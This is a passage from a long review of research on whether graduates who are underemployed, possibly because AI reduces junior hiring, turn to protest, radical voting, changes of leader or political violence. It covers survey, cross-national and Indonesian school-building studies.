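The model fits the finding that income shortfalls matter for strikes and demonstrations but not for petitions. It fits voting less well because, with the fuller controls, an income shortfall also widened the gap in turnout between more and less educated people, even though voting takes very little time. The model's equations also imply that people work less when their pay falls, but a graduate with rent to pay may take extra shifts instead.

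To test for self-selection, Campante and Chor controlled for religiosity and for how far people placed themselves from the centre of a left–right scale. β<sub>2</sub> became slightly more negative (−0.0264), so the result probably does not arise because people with extreme views choose badly paid careers. However, where people place themselves on the scale when interviewed is a poor guide to whether they were activists at 18.

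Wage research gives some support to self-selection. IZA World of Labor, which summarises economic research for policymakers, notes that some people accept jobs below their qualifications for non-financial benefits. Studies that compare different people at one time find that overeducated workers earn significantly less. Studies that follow the same people over time suggest that overeducation alone carries no wage penalty, at least among men. Much of the apparent penalty may therefore come from differences between the workers rather than between their jobs. Graduates who cannot enter a profession because of AI have not chosen their situation, so they may react differently from the overeducated workers in past surveys.

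None of this shows that low income causes protest. Respondents took the survey once, and it covered protests at any time in the past. A respondent may have joined a strike years before falling behind, or may have fallen behind because of an arrest at a demonstration. A stronger test would follow the same graduates before and after they lost good jobs, and compare them with similar graduates who kept theirs.

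Educated people may also protest more because they know more about politics. Pellicer, Assaad and colleagues (2017) examined this in *Grievances or Skills?*, using surveys of people aged 21 to 29 in Egypt and Tunisia. Respondents with more education knew more about politics and were more likely to vote, and in Egypt they were more likely to have taken part in the 2011 uprising. They were not generally less happy or less satisfied with their lives. Controlling for political knowledge considerably weakened the link between education and participation, while controlling for grievance barely changed it.

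The study also compares siblings with different levels of education, to remove the influence of family background. For the Egyptian uprising, its main text describes the link with education in this comparison as robust, but according to its conclusion the link virtually disappears. Most of the data also come from after the uprisings, when some grievances may have faded. The study is still a useful warning that the presence of many graduates in a crowd does not show that they are disappointed.

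### Unemployment and bad jobs in the Arab world

*Does Unemployment Drive Political Violence and Protest?* (Paasonen 2022), a policy brief for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, used surveys from the Middle East and North Africa and found that unemployed people were no more likely than others to take part in demonstrations or to accept political violence. This is a problem for the simplest version of the opportunity cost argument, which predicts that unemployed people will protest the most because they have the most free time. It is also a problem for governments that hope to prevent unrest just by creating jobs.

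Comparing unemployed people with employed people may hide differences among those with jobs. Someone who sells phone cases on the street might count as employed, unemployed or neither. Paasonen (2025), in *It's not just about jobs*, points out that the lines between unemployment, employment and informal work are especially blurred in the Global South, and that people with jobs are a very mixed group. If people with bad jobs protest as much as people with none, the unemployed will not seem unusually likely to protest.

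This later study therefore examined employment quality in several Arab Mediterranean countries, using more detailed survey data on work than earlier research. Tampere University, where Paasonen did the research, announced in 2024 that the study found that employment quality affects participation in protests and political violence. That finding is more relevant to underemployed graduates than the finding on unemployment, because underemployed graduates have jobs.

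The two results are compatible with Campante and Chor's, because that study measures income and so includes many people who work but earn less than expected. But Paasonen's studies cover people with all levels of education, in countries with much more informal work than the United States or western Europe. They are better evidence that unemployment is a poor warning sign than evidence of what American law graduates will do.

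### Overeducated workers in Spain

Voces and Caínzos (2022), in *The Political Significance of Overeducation*, studied overeducated workers in Spain, a rich democracy where many people hold jobs that require less education than they have. They analysed about 3,600 employees born after 1960, using surveys carried out after the 2015 and 2016 elections.

The effect of overeducation is hard to separate from the effects of education and of the job itself, because overeducation is the difference between the education a person has and the education the job requires. Graduates who work in shops may protest less than lawyers because shop workers in general protest less, and they may protest more than other shop workers because graduates in general protest more.

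To isolate the effect of a mismatch between education and job, Voces and Caínzos started from people whose education matches their jobs. In an invented example, graduates in graduate jobs average 4 on a ten-point protest scale, and people with basic schooling in basic jobs average 2. Suppose the data show that education counts for three-quarters and the job for one-quarter. A graduate in a basic job should then score 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5. If such graduates actually average 4.5, the extra point is the effect of the mismatch.

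A model that gave overeducation the same effect at every age showed no link with protest. A link appeared when the effect could vary with age and the model counted only severe mismatches, such as a university graduate in a job that requires basic schooling. At 25, severely overeducated workers scored 1.2 points higher on the ten-point scale. The difference was 0.9 points at 35 and 0.6 at 50, after which it was no longer statistically significant. Young overeducated workers were also less likely to believe that politicians cared what people like them thought.

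Other attitudes changed little. Severely overeducated workers were 0.3 points less satisfied with how democracy worked on a ten-point scale, about the same difference as for part-time workers. Overeducation had no detectable effect on trust in parliament and parties or on whether people voted. Voces and Caínzos conclude that overeducation matters politically but is not a major threat to stability.

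The effect may also be unusually strong in Spain, because the Indignados protest movement and new parties such as Podemos had spent years drawing attention to well-educated young people with poor jobs. Burris (1983), in *The Social and Political Consequences of Overeducation*, found no relationship between overeducation and political alienation, and argued that any political effects might depend on a movement that speaks for overeducated people. Later results are mixed. According to Voces and Caínzos, a 2006 study by Vaisey found clear effects in the United States only among men. In 2022, Wiedner found that overeducated people in Britain were more likely to intend to vote for the left, but found no such effect in Germany and no effect on support for the far right in either country.

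The Spanish study is the closest match to the AI forecast because it measures underemployment directly and finds the strongest effect among people in their twenties. But it covers only one country in the aftermath of a deep recession, and its surveys cannot show whether the same people will calm down as they age. It also conflicts with Campante and Chor, who found that education affected how people respond to a low income more consistently than youth did.

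### How disappointed people vote

In a democracy, voting for a radical party takes much less effort than organising a protest movement. Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022), in *Disappointed Expectations*, studied radical voting in Germany's 2017 federal election. They trained a machine-learning model on a long-running household survey to predict people's occupational status from their father's occupation and education, and from their own childhood circumstances. They then subtracted each person's actual status from the prediction. A surgeon's son who becomes a poorly paid musician has a large shortfall, as does a skilled worker's son who becomes a casual cleaner.

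A shortfall of one standard deviation was associated with increases of one to two percentage points in both abstention and votes for radical parties, whose baseline support was about 14%. Support for mainstream parties was about three points lower. Kurer and van Staalduinen compared people with similar education and income, so the result does not simply reflect poverty. As a rough illustration, if AI caused a shortfall of this size for a tenth of the electorate and the relationship were causal, mainstream parties would lose about 0.3 percentage points nationally. That could decide a close election, but it is much too small to be a voter revolt.

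Non-graduates with a shortfall were more likely to vote for the radical right, which in Germany meant the Alternative für Deutschland. This tendency was much weaker among graduates, who leaned slightly towards the radical left instead, although that estimate is imprecise. People who fell short of high-status fathers also turned to the radical left, whereas those who fell short of fathers in low-skilled jobs turned to the radical right. The German evidence therefore suggests that the left would gain if AI mainly harms the children of professionals.

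In Germany, the link between falling short and voting for radical parties was much weaker among women than among men, and for the radical left it was close to zero. This contrasts with the prediction in the UnHerd commentary described earlier that poor graduate prospects will radicalise young women. The link may be weaker among women partly because the model uses fathers' jobs as the standard, while women may compare themselves with their mothers. The study also covers adults of all ages, so the pattern among recent graduates may differ.

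The effect of disappointed expectations might fade over time. People born when upward mobility was common expected to do at least as well as their parents, and Kurer and van Staalduinen suggest that younger generations may expect less. AI could interrupt that adjustment, because today's students chose their degrees before they knew which jobs would remain.

Insecure work has similar political effects beyond Germany. *Employment fears may explain rise of extremist parties across Europe* (2022) reports that people with insecure work were more likely to vote for radical parties of both the left and the right in the 2017 French and Dutch elections. The study did not look specifically at graduates.

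Disappointed graduates may not blame AI, even if it is responsible. In Big Issue's *Is AI pushing jobless young graduates to the far right?*, Oxford political scientist Ben Ansell describes a group on the alternative right who feel they should be high earners. They tend to direct their anger at immigrants, or at people they think have benefited from diversity programmes, rather than at technology. Ansell doubts that AI has yet affected enough people in Britain to cause a middle-class revolt.

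In the United States, disappointed graduates already have considerable influence through ordinary politics. Zingher (2026) shows that turnout and campaign involvement rise with education, and that the Democratic Party relies increasingly on graduates' votes. The party therefore has a strong reason to take up their complaints, which could channel discontent into primaries and legislation instead of unrest.

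### Withdrawal and emigration

Some people respond to disappointment by giving up on politics, so forecasters can't assume that every disappointed graduate will become an activist. In the German study, abstention rose with the size of the shortfall, and people who fell short were also less likely to feel close to any party. In Egypt and Tunisia, Pellicer and colleagues found that people with more grievances were slightly less likely to take part in politics than others with the same education. A British graduate who had applied for more than 200 jobs in five months told Big Issue that she no longer cared as much about voting, though one interview is weak evidence.

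Spain is a partial exception, since overeducated workers there were no less likely to vote and belonged to slightly more associations. Researchers do not know why people with similar jobs respond so differently. In *The Political Consequences of Work*, Selenko, Schilbach and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 years of studies and concluded that it is still poorly understood how specific working conditions affect political participation.

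Other graduates leave the country. Emigrants no longer join demonstrations at home or appear in the surveys that researchers use to study protest. Suppose that 100 graduates are badly disappointed, 20 of them are angry enough to protest, and 15 of those 20 move abroad. A survey of the 85 who remain would find five protesters, or about 6%, although 20% of the original group were angry enough to protest. Surveys in countries with high emigration could therefore understate how strongly graduates react to bad jobs, even though emigration does reduce the number of protesters at home.

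Emigration relieves the pressure only if other countries have jobs to offer. An engineer from a country with few graduate jobs can look for work in Germany or the United States as long as firms there are hiring. If AI reduces junior hiring in all of these countries at once, more of the disappointed graduates will have to stay at home.

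## Cross-national evidence on protest and the fall of governments

Underpaid graduates may protest more than well-paid ones without affecting who governs. Researchers therefore also compare countries to see whether leaders and regimes fall more often where people are well educated but the economy is weak.

### Changes of leader in 144 countries

In the second half of their study, Campante and Chor counted how often each country's chief executive changed in seven five-year windows between 1976 and 2010. Countries averaged 1.07 changes per window, and 61% of windows had at least one, so the base rate of leadership change is high.

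The count covers much more than governments that protesters bring down, including ordinary elections and retirements. It also includes every acting leader, even if the original leader came back, so a prime minister's handover to a deputy during surgery counts the same as a coup.

Campante and Chor measure education as the average years of secondary schooling among people aged 25 and over. For the economy, they first used the income residuals from their survey analysis, taking the median among people with at least some university-preparatory schooling in each of 71 countries. Where educated people earned less than predicted, more schooling went with more changes of leader. If the median residual was one standard deviation (0.226 deciles) below zero, an extra year of schooling went with about 28% more changes. This is the closest that the cross-national evidence comes to measuring disappointment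 among educated people. But most countries were surveyed too rarely to follow over time, so this test can only compare countries with one another, and they differ in many other ways.

To follow the same countries over time, Campante and Chor replaced the income residual with GDP per head, adjusted for prices, and estimated this equation for 144 countries:

log(expected changes of leader) = γ<sub>0</sub> × changes in the previous window + γ<sub>1</sub> × schooling + γ<sub>2</sub> × (schooling × log GDP per head) + γ<sub>3</sub> × log GDP per head + other characteristics + country + period

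Schooling in 2000 and average GDP per head in 1996–2000, for example, help to explain changes of leader in 2001–05. The country term controls for permanent features of a country, such as a constitution with short terms of office. The period term controls for shocks that hit many countries at once, such as the end of the Cold War. The most important coefficient is γ<sub>2</sub>, which is negative if extra schooling goes with more changes of leader when GDP per head is low than when it is high. It was negative in all seven published versions and significant at the 5% level in five.

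In the simplest version of the model, γ<sub>1</sub> is 0.968 and γ<sub>2</sub> is −0.119. An extra year of secondary schooling is associated with about 9% more changes of leader in a country with GDP per head of $1,600, and about 16% fewer in a country with $15,200. The sign reverses at around $3,400, so in this version more schooling is associated with more changes of leader only in countries poorer than that.

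A fall in GDP per head has the opposite pattern. With γ<sub>3</sub> at 0.303, a 10% fall is associated with about 3% more changes of leader where adults average five years of secondary schooling, which would raise the average number of changes per window from 1.07 to 1.10. Where adults average one year, the same fall is associated with about 2% fewer changes. These figures are rough because the estimate of γ<sub>3</sub> is imprecise, but they are small for a fall in GDP that most people would call a depression.

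Campante and Chor estimate that a rise of one standard deviation in schooling, combined with a fall of one standard deviation in GDP per head, roughly triples the odds that a country changes its leader at least once in five years. But the standard deviation of GDP per head mostly reflects the gap between rich and poor countries, and a fall of that size would cut a country's income by 73%. If GDP per head fell by 10% instead, the same calculation would raise the odds by about 10%, and the chance of a change of leader from 61% to about 63%. Campante and Chor do not intend their models to give conclusive forecasts for particular countries.

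### Secondary schooling and the over-25s

The cross-national result is for secondary schooling rather than the university education of the graduates in the AI forecast. When Campante and Chor added primary and university-level education to the regression, only the coefficient on the interaction between secondary schooling and GDP was significant (−0.218). The university-level coefficient was 0.270 with a standard error of 0.468, which is too imprecise to rule out an effect as strong as that of secondary schooling.

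One reason for the imprecision is that the average adult in the sample had only 0.29 years of university-level education, and this varied little between countries. Campante and Chor also suggest that graduates may be less vulnerable to national downturns. If that is why graduates made no detectable difference before 2010, AI could change the result by removing that protection.

When GDP per head was low, a larger share of people aged 25 to 39 in the population over 15 was also associated with more changes of leader. The share aged 15 to 24 made no detectable difference, contrary to what accounts of youth revolts usually suggest. Campante and Chor think people in the older group worry more about their immediate job prospects.

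Adding these age groups also weakened the main result. The coefficient on the interaction between schooling and GDP shrank to −0.165 and was no longer significant, though it regained significance with methods designed for short panels in which politics changes slowly. The panel therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of an educated population from that of a large generation of working-age adults.

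If the age pattern holds for AI-driven underemployment, the political effects may be delayed. Americans who are now 22 to 25 and struggling to enter exposed occupations will all be in the 25-to-39 group by 2030. But the panel includes everyone of that age, with or without a degree, and most of its countries are poorer than the United States.

### Why GDP per head says little about graduate jobs

GDP per head is an average over the whole population, so it can rise while graduates do badly. India's economy grew quickly in 2022 despite high graduate unemployment. AI could widen this gap if firms produce more with fewer junior staff. GDP per head would then rise as graduate hiring fell, and the equation above would predict fewer changes of leader in a well-educated country.

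Across 71 countries, Campante and Chor found a correlation of only 0.11 between GDP per head and the median income residual of educated people, which is the gap between their actual and predicted incomes. GDP per head therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation in this gap between countries.

They also tried a measure meant to be closer to the income residual. In each five-year window, they predicted every country's GDP per head from its schooling, population and share of working-age adults, then subtracted the prediction from the actual figure. This "GDP residual" is negative when a country is poorer than its education suggests. It was no better, since its correlation with the income residual was −0.11, which has the wrong sign.

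Most of the results held after the switch to the GDP residual. The exception was the version that recorded only whether a country changed its leader during the window, which showed an effect with ordinary GDP per head but not with the residual. This version matters because it doesn't count a single messy succession with several acting leaders as three or four changes.

Turnover is higher when a weak economy and an educated population occur together. This finding is consistent with graduate grievance, but better-informed voters punishing bad economic management would also produce it.

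### When the rules change as well as the ruler

Changes of leader are routine in democracies, so Campante and Chor also looked at whether countries became more democratic. They ran similar regressions on 133 countries using the Polity IV dataset's 0 to 10 score, which rates how open and competitive a political system is. Schooling alone had no detectable effect. But more secondary schooling was associated with a rising score when GDP per head was low. This held in every version of the test, although in one it was significant only at the 10% level.

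The effect is again modest for realistic shocks. A rise of one standard deviation in schooling, combined with a fall of one standard deviation in GDP per head, is associated with a gain of about 1.1 points out of 10. As before, a fall that large means losing roughly 70% of national income. A 10% fall would give a gain of less than a tenth of a point.

A one-point gain in a country's Polity IV score is not necessarily a regime change, since a dictator may earn one by allowing an opposition party too weak to threaten his position. The data are also thinnest where regime change is most likely, because Campante and Chor dropped periods that Polity IV classes as foreign interruption or domestic transition.

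The result has almost no predictive value for rich democracies. A quarter of the observations already had democracy scores of at least 9.4, and a country at the top of the scale can only move down. People who worry about AI and regime change in the United States or western Europe usually fear that democracy will erode, but the panel links educated populations in hard times with movement towards democracy.

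Research confined to authoritarian countries has found a clearer role for universities. In *Learning Democracy*, Sanborn and Thyne (2014) analysed 85 periods of authoritarian rule between 1970 and 2008. Higher levels of primary and university education were both associated with transitions to democracy, especially where women as well as men were educated. In *Educating those who will overthrow you* (2014), a summary for general readers, they add that education had little effect on authoritarian regimes while the economy was healthy, but that during downturns the number of enrolled students strongly predicted a regime's fall.

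This result seems to contradict the weak one for university education in the larger panel, perhaps because the two studies measure different people. Campante and Chor used the education of everyone aged 25 and over, most of whom left education long ago, while Sanborn and Thyne used enrolment, which counts current students. Sanborn and Thyne treat a downturn as a sign that graduates have fewer opportunities, but it is only an indirect one, for the same reasons as GDP per head. Their result could mean that students turn against the regime because they foresee poor careers, or that a crisis weakens the regime and students are best placed to take advantage.

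### Students who can organise and graduates with a grievance

Those two readings lead to different forecasts about AI. If universities cause protest by bringing together thousands of young people with free time, shared meeting places and student unions, protest should rise soon after a university opens, even if its graduates find good jobs. The protesters would mostly be people like Nadia when she was a law student. If the cause is graduates' disappointment, protest should rise a few years later, where graduate jobs are scarce, and among people like Nadia now that she manages a shoe shop.

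Dahlum and Wig (2020), in *Chaos on Campus*, provide the best evidence that universities themselves increase protest. They divided 62 countries in Africa and Central America into small grid cells and recorded the universities and protests in each from 1991 to 2016. They then compared the change in protest in cells that gained universities with the change elsewhere. For example, if protests rose from two a year to five in a cell with a new university, and from two to three in cells without one, the estimated effect of the university would be two extra protests a year.

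Dahlum and Wig found more protest in places with growing numbers of universities. They tested whether governments had built universities in towns that were already becoming restless, which would produce the same pattern, and found no sign of such trends. They also found that university-related protests were more likely in dictatorships, and that protests in university locations were more likely to concern democracy and human rights.

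These details fit the idea that universities give people a place to organise somewhat better than the idea that frustrated graduates drive the protests. If bad jobs were the main complaint, protesters would probably make more demands about work, although people angry about unemployment may well march for democracy if they blame a corrupt regime for it. The location of the protests also fits the first idea better. Graduates often move to larger cities to look for work, so a study that counts protests near the university will miss many of them.

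In a related study of Africa, *Educating Demonstrators*, Dahlum and Wig (2018) measured the education of local people instead of the presence of a campus. They matched more than 600,000 survey respondents to the locations of protests and found more protest in areas with more educated populations. To check whether education was the cause, they used the locations of colonial-era Christian missions. Missions often ran schools, and people near them tend to be more educated today. If missions affect modern protest only by raising education, any extra protest near old missions must be due to education.

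That assumption could fail if, for instance, missions also left behind churches that now help people to organise, or if missionaries chose places that later grew into towns. Dahlum and Wig found mixed evidence on why educated areas protest more, some consistent with grievance and some with better opportunities to mobilise. Many of the educated people in this study never went to university, so its findings have only limited bearing on graduates.

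The share of students in the population is a more direct measure of the capacity to organise. In *Students and Protests*, Ustyuzhanin, Korotayev and Sawyer (2022) examined about 150 countries between 1919 and 2017 and found more peaceful anti-government demonstrations when students made up a larger share of the population. This held after adjusting for GDP per head, economic growth, democracy, urbanisation, the average schooling of adults and the share of people in their twenties. The number of demonstrations rose faster once students exceeded about 5% of the population, but the study found no link between the student share and riots.

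Adults' schooling was also associated with more demonstrations, but not with more of the large non-violent campaigns that aim to change a regime or end an occupation. The student share was associated with more of both. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues argue that students behave differently from other educated people because they have free time, energy and few commitments. Graduates with jobs and children have much more to lose by protesting. The researchers do not claim to prove causation, and their study cannot show whether the students expected to find good jobs.

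Student participation also seems to affect whether a movement is violent. Dahlum (2019), in *Students in the streets*, collected data on who took part in campaigns for regime change between 1900 and 2006. Campaigns with many students and graduates were more likely to be non-violent. They were also somewhat more likely to succeed, but only because they were non-violent.

This study covers only campaigns that had already begun, so it offers no evidence on whether unhappy graduates make a campaign more likely to start. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues criticise it for treating students and educated people as one group. They also note that researchers can identify participants only after the event, so the measure cannot be used for prediction. The main lesson for a forecaster is that if graduates do form a mass movement, it will more likely resemble a series of marches than an armed uprising.

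Success also depends on who else joins. Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen (2024) report in *The Pillars of Protest* that mass movements are more likely to bring democratic change when they are large and non-violent and cut across social divisions. A movement of only disappointed lawyers and programmers would be narrow. But AI-exposed occupations with few graduates have been shrinking too, at least in the American payroll data, so educated organisers might find allies among clerks and call-centre workers.

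If campuses matter mainly as places to organise, AI will affect protest partly through enrolment. Graduates who can't find work may return to university, which would put more people on campus with more free time. But school-leavers may decide that a degree is no longer worth the cost, which would reduce enrolment. No cross-national study has tested either possibility with AI. One more campus would probably change less in a rich democracy, where universities are already common, than it does in a provincial African town.

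### Youth unemployment and education together

In *Youth Unemployment, Education and Political Instability*, Azeng and Yogo (2015) attempted a more direct test of the forecast by considering joblessness and education together in 40 developing countries between 1991 and 2009. They measured instability on a scale of political violence that combines civil and ethnic violence with civil and ethnic war. They also looked at coups.

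They use an unusual measure of unemployment, the percentage of unemployed people who are aged 15 to 24 rather than the percentage of young people who are unemployed. If a country has 100 young and 100 older people out of work, the figure is 50%, and it stays at 50% if a recession doubles both numbers. If the recession only puts another 100 older people out of work, the figure falls to 33%, even though just as many young people are unemployed.

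In the main version of Azeng and Yogo's analysis, an unemployment rate ten percentage points higher went with about 0.6 points more violence, which is large next to the average level of 0.71. In some versions, unemployment went with less violence where people had more schooling. Azeng and Yogo emphasise this result, arguing that educated people have more to lose by rebelling. But in the version that also adjusts for inequality and democracy, the link between unemployment and violence was stronger where people had more schooling. That version uses only 143 of the 421 observations, so neither result is secure. Schooling is also a national average, so the study cannot identify countries where the unemployed themselves are educated.

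The evidence on coups is weaker still. The data contain only three successful coups and seven failed attempts. Azeng and Yogo found no effect on successful coups, and an effect on failed ones that depended on the version. They suggest that youth unemployment leads to demonstrations rather than to the overthrow of governments, but they did not analyse any data on demonstrations.

Many of the least stable countries are almost absent from the sample. Chile, Jamaica, Mexico, the Philippines and Thailand each contribute 19 years of data, while Haiti, Liberia, Niger and Sierra Leone each contribute one. Governments in crisis rarely carry out labour surveys, so the sample overrepresents stable countries.

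Azeng and Yogo found a significant link between youth unemployment and political instability across 24 countries in an earlier version of their paper, *Youth Unemployment and Political Instability in Selected Developing Countries*. With a larger sample, they later concluded that the relationship is not robust. Growth, inflation and inequality affect both unemployment and instability, and Azeng and Yogo describe youth unemployment as "the symptom rather than the illness".

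None of the cross-national studies reviewed here, including those since 2022, measures graduate unemployment or overeducation directly. The closest recent one, *The role of youth bulge on political instability*, covers more than 100 countries from 1984 to 2019. It examines how unemployment and democracy change the link between large young generations and instability, but it looks at the labour market as a whole, not at graduates.

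The missing study would need figures on underemployment among recent graduates for many countries and years. Even basic figures on youth unemployment were available for only a few years in many of the countries that Azeng and Yogo examined, and figures on graduates' occupations are likely to be scarcer. The New York Fed's series for the United States is long enough, but the country has had only six changes of president since the series began, all after scheduled elections. That is far too few to show whether underemployed graduates bring governments down.

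## Cross-national evidence on terrorism, insurgency and civil war

Terrorism, insurgency and civil war are much rarer than demonstrations or changes of leader, and they need people willing to kill. Most statistical studies find less of this violence in countries where education has expanded quickly, which is the opposite of what we would expect if surplus graduates caused it. Terrorism is a partial exception.

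### What 42 studies found

*Does Education Lead to Pacification?* (Østby, Urdal and Dupuy, 2018) is the first systematic review of quantitative research on whether education is related to political violence. It covers 42 studies published between 1996 and 2016, which examine how much education people have, how fast it has expanded, how unequally it is shared and what it teaches.

Most of the studies link more education to less violence. According to *Does More Education Stem Political Violence?* (2018), the American Educational Research Association's press release about the review, this holds for primary, secondary and higher education and for most forms of armed conflict. A lack of schooling among men appears to be the strongest predictor of conflict. Unequal access to education between ethnic or religious groups also seems to make conflict more likely.

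The reviewers still call the relationship between education and violence complex, because it depends on the type of violence, on other conditions in the country and on whether researchers compare countries or individuals. Well-educated countries have fewer civil wars, yet terrorists and perpetrators of genocide often have more schooling than their compatriots. Both can be true because a country's average level of education doesn't determine which of its citizens turn to violence.

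In *Greed, grievance, or graduates?*, Ives and Breslawski (2022) compared localities in Africa and Central America and found that violence was most likely where an ethnic group was both well educated and excluded from national politics. They argue that education makes people more eager to act on their grievances, and that people who cannot bring about change by voting or marching are more likely to support rebels. Unemployed law graduates in a rich democracy can vote, campaign and run for office, so the same theory predicts that these graduates would pursue their grievances through ordinary politics.

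The 42 studies are weaker evidence than one might expect from so many studies. Cross-national studies of civil war analyse many of the same wars, so their results are not independent. Rohner and Saia (2020), in *Education and Conflict*, also point out that none of the 42 used a randomised trial or an instrumental variable, which is an outside influence on schooling that could affect violence only through schooling. Countries with more schooling may have fewer wars because good governments both build more schools and avoid more wars.

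### Youth bulges, universities and terrorism

The best-known evidence that expanding universities can be dangerous comes from Urdal (2006). *A Clash of Generations?* tested whether countries with a youth bulge, an unusually large share of young people in the adult population, had more political violence. The data cover internal armed conflict from 1950 to 2000, and terrorism and rioting from 1984 to 1995. The study counts any conflict that kills at least 25 people in battle in a year, a threshold far below what most people would call a civil war.

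Youth bulges went with more of all three kinds of violence. Urdal then tested whether other conditions made the link stronger. Urdal (2007), in *The Demographics of Political Violence*, summarises the results:

| Youth bulge combined with | Armed conflict | Terrorism | Riots and violent demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | Higher risk | Higher risk | Higher risk |
| Growth in higher education | No significant effect | Higher risk | No significant effect |
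| Economic decline | No significant effect | Higher risk | No significant effect |
| Very autocratic or very democratic government | Higher risk | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Many children and old people per worker | No significant effect | No significant effect | Higher risk |

Growth in higher education therefore strengthened the link between youth bulges and terrorism, but not the links with rioting or armed conflict. The result is fragile because the last four rows contain twelve tests. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 46% (1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>). Four of the twelve were significant, which is more than chance would usually produce, but any one of them could still be a false positive.

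The size of the youth bulge also matters. Urdal (2012), a later United Nations paper also titled *A Clash of Generations?*, reports that each extra percentage point in young people's share of the adult population raises the risk of armed conflict by more than 4%. Where the share exceeds 35%, the risk is 150% higher than in a country with a typical developed country's age structure. In 2000, the share was 35% or more in 44 developing countries and 17% or less in almost all developed countries. The combination that Urdal linked with terrorism is therefore missing from most of the countries where AI now affects graduate hiring most visibly.

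Two influential studies of civil war found no effect of youth bulges, which Urdal attributes to how they defined a youth bulge. Both studies divided the number of people aged 15 to 24 by the whole population, whereas Urdal divides it by the population aged 15 and over. Suppose two countries each have 100 people, including 20 aged 15 to 24, but one has 40 children under 15 and the other has 20. Young people are 20% of the total population in both countries, but they are 33% of those aged 15 and over in the first and 25% in the second. Only Urdal's measure reflects that young people in the first country face more competition from one another and have fewer elders.

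Even with the better measure, the link between youth bulges and unrest is inconsistent. Urdal reports that in a study of 55 cities in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, large numbers of young men were generally not associated with more disorder, violent or peaceful. Youth bulges also did not significantly raise the risk of conflict in countries where birth rates were falling fast.

### Why university expansion can be both safe and risky

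Østby and Urdal (2011) concluded in *Education and Conflict*, a review of 30 studies, that rapid expansion of higher education "is not a threat", and the 2018 review reached the same conclusion. These findings conflict less with the 2006 result on terrorism than they seem to.

The reassuring evidence is largely about armed conflict, and the 2006 article also found that expanding universities did not make youth bulges more likely to lead to armed conflict. A cause that radicalises only a few dozen graduates could increase terrorism without changing the risk of war. The article linked university expansion to more terrorism only when combined with a youth bulge, and an average across all countries could easily hide that link.

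The more important reason is that expansion produces a surplus only where employers do not want the extra graduates, and enrolment figures do not measure employer demand. *Education Creates Peace*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), finds little evidence that rapid expansion causes conflict in itself, and says the difficulty lies in creating economies with opportunities for educated people. Urdal's 2012 paper warns that a lack of jobs for graduates may contribute to future instability, and his 2022 presentation describes the economic benefits of education as "contingent on the labor market".

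AI could create a surplus of graduates by reducing demand for them, even if higher education does not expand. Neither the finding that expansion is safe nor the 2006 finding on terrorism covers a fall in demand, so they give little reason for either reassurance or alarm about AI.

Barakat and Urdal (2009) studied education and youth bulges in 120 countries between 1970 and 2000. According to Urdal's summary, large numbers of young men were more likely to be associated with armed conflict where few men had secondary education, especially in low- and middle-income countries. Education did not weaken this link in mainly agricultural societies, perhaps because they have few jobs that reward it. The study found no evidence that rapid growth in secondary or higher education increased conflict.

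*Political Violence and Youth Bulges* (Ibrahim, 2019) covers 159 countries from 1971 to 2008 and compares the fifth with the highest youth unemployment to the fifth with the lowest. Where youth unemployment was high, one extra percentage point in the share of young people was associated with a 26% higher likelihood of riots and a 46% higher likelihood of guerrilla war. Where it was low, a youth bulge was not significantly associated with any form of violence.

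Among the high-unemployment countries, faster growth in secondary and university enrolment went with a 12.3% lower likelihood of civil war, but this reduction shrank by about 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point in the youth share. It reached zero at a youth share of roughly 25%, above which faster enrolment growth was associated with a higher likelihood of civil war. Rich countries are well below this level, so even Ibrahim's results do not suggest that expanding universities would make civil war more likely there.

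Ibrahim's estimates are less precise than they look. The unemployment figures cover all young people, whatever their education, and the enrolment figures combine schools with universities. The model also compares countries without controlling for their permanent features, so a long history of bad government may explain a country's high unemployment, rapid population growth and guerrillas.

### What Indonesia's new schools did to violence

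The cross-national studies cannot rule out that peaceful countries invest more in education. Rohner and Saia tried to solve this problem by studying a single policy in Indonesia, where the government used oil money to build more than 61,000 primary schools between 1974 and 1978, more than doubling the country's total. Some districts received many more schools per child than others, partly because they had fewer to begin with.

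Existing data on violence did not go back far enough, so Rohner and Saia built their own from over 820,000 newspaper pages, covering 289 districts from 1955 to 1994. They then compared changes in violence between districts that received more new schools and those that received fewer. Violence followed similar trends in both groups before 1974. Afterwards, 1.25 extra schools per 1,000 children reduced the risk of conflict by a quarter of its initial level. The effect grew over time, which is consistent with education being the cause, because the first pupils took years to reach fighting age. In a summary of an earlier version, Rohner and Saia put the fall at three-quarters by the end of the period, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

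The new schools did not reduce peaceful protest. Rohner and Saia conclude that education moves people from violence towards protest, which is consistent with the cross-national evidence that educated populations protest more.

There are two likely reasons why schooling reduced violence. The effect was larger in districts where education paid better, which suggests that people with better prospects had more to lose by fighting. It was also larger in religiously divided districts, and people exposed to the programme had more trust in other religions. If better prospects keep people peaceful, AI could undo some of the benefit by taking those prospects away, but the tolerance people learned at school should last even if they end up in bad jobs.

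The evidence on prospects is the weaker of the two. A 2001 study by Esther Duflo estimated that an extra year of schooling under this programme raised men's hourly wages by about 8%. Roodman (2022), in *Schooling and Labor Market Consequences of School Construction in Indonesia*, corrected errors in the data and used methods better suited to the weak link between new schools and years of schooling. The estimate rose slightly, to 0.108 on a logarithmic scale, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.63 to 1.02. The data are compatible with anything from a large loss to a very large gain. Roodman did not examine conflict, so the fall in violence may be real even if higher wages did not cause it.

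Rohner and Saia's study is the strongest causal evidence that education reduces violence, but it concerns primary schools in a poor country. University education probably affects political violence differently.

### Why terrorists are often well educated

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many politicians called for more aid and education to prevent terrorism. Krueger and Maleckova (2002), in *Education, Poverty, Political Violence and Terrorism*, found little support for this. Dawn's *Suicide bombers are educated men* reports that they examined 129 members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah who had died in operations against Israel. These men were less likely than other Lebanese people to come from poor families, and more likely to have finished secondary school. Krueger and Maleckova also found that Israeli settlers who attacked Palestinians in the early 1980s came overwhelmingly from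 high-paying occupations.

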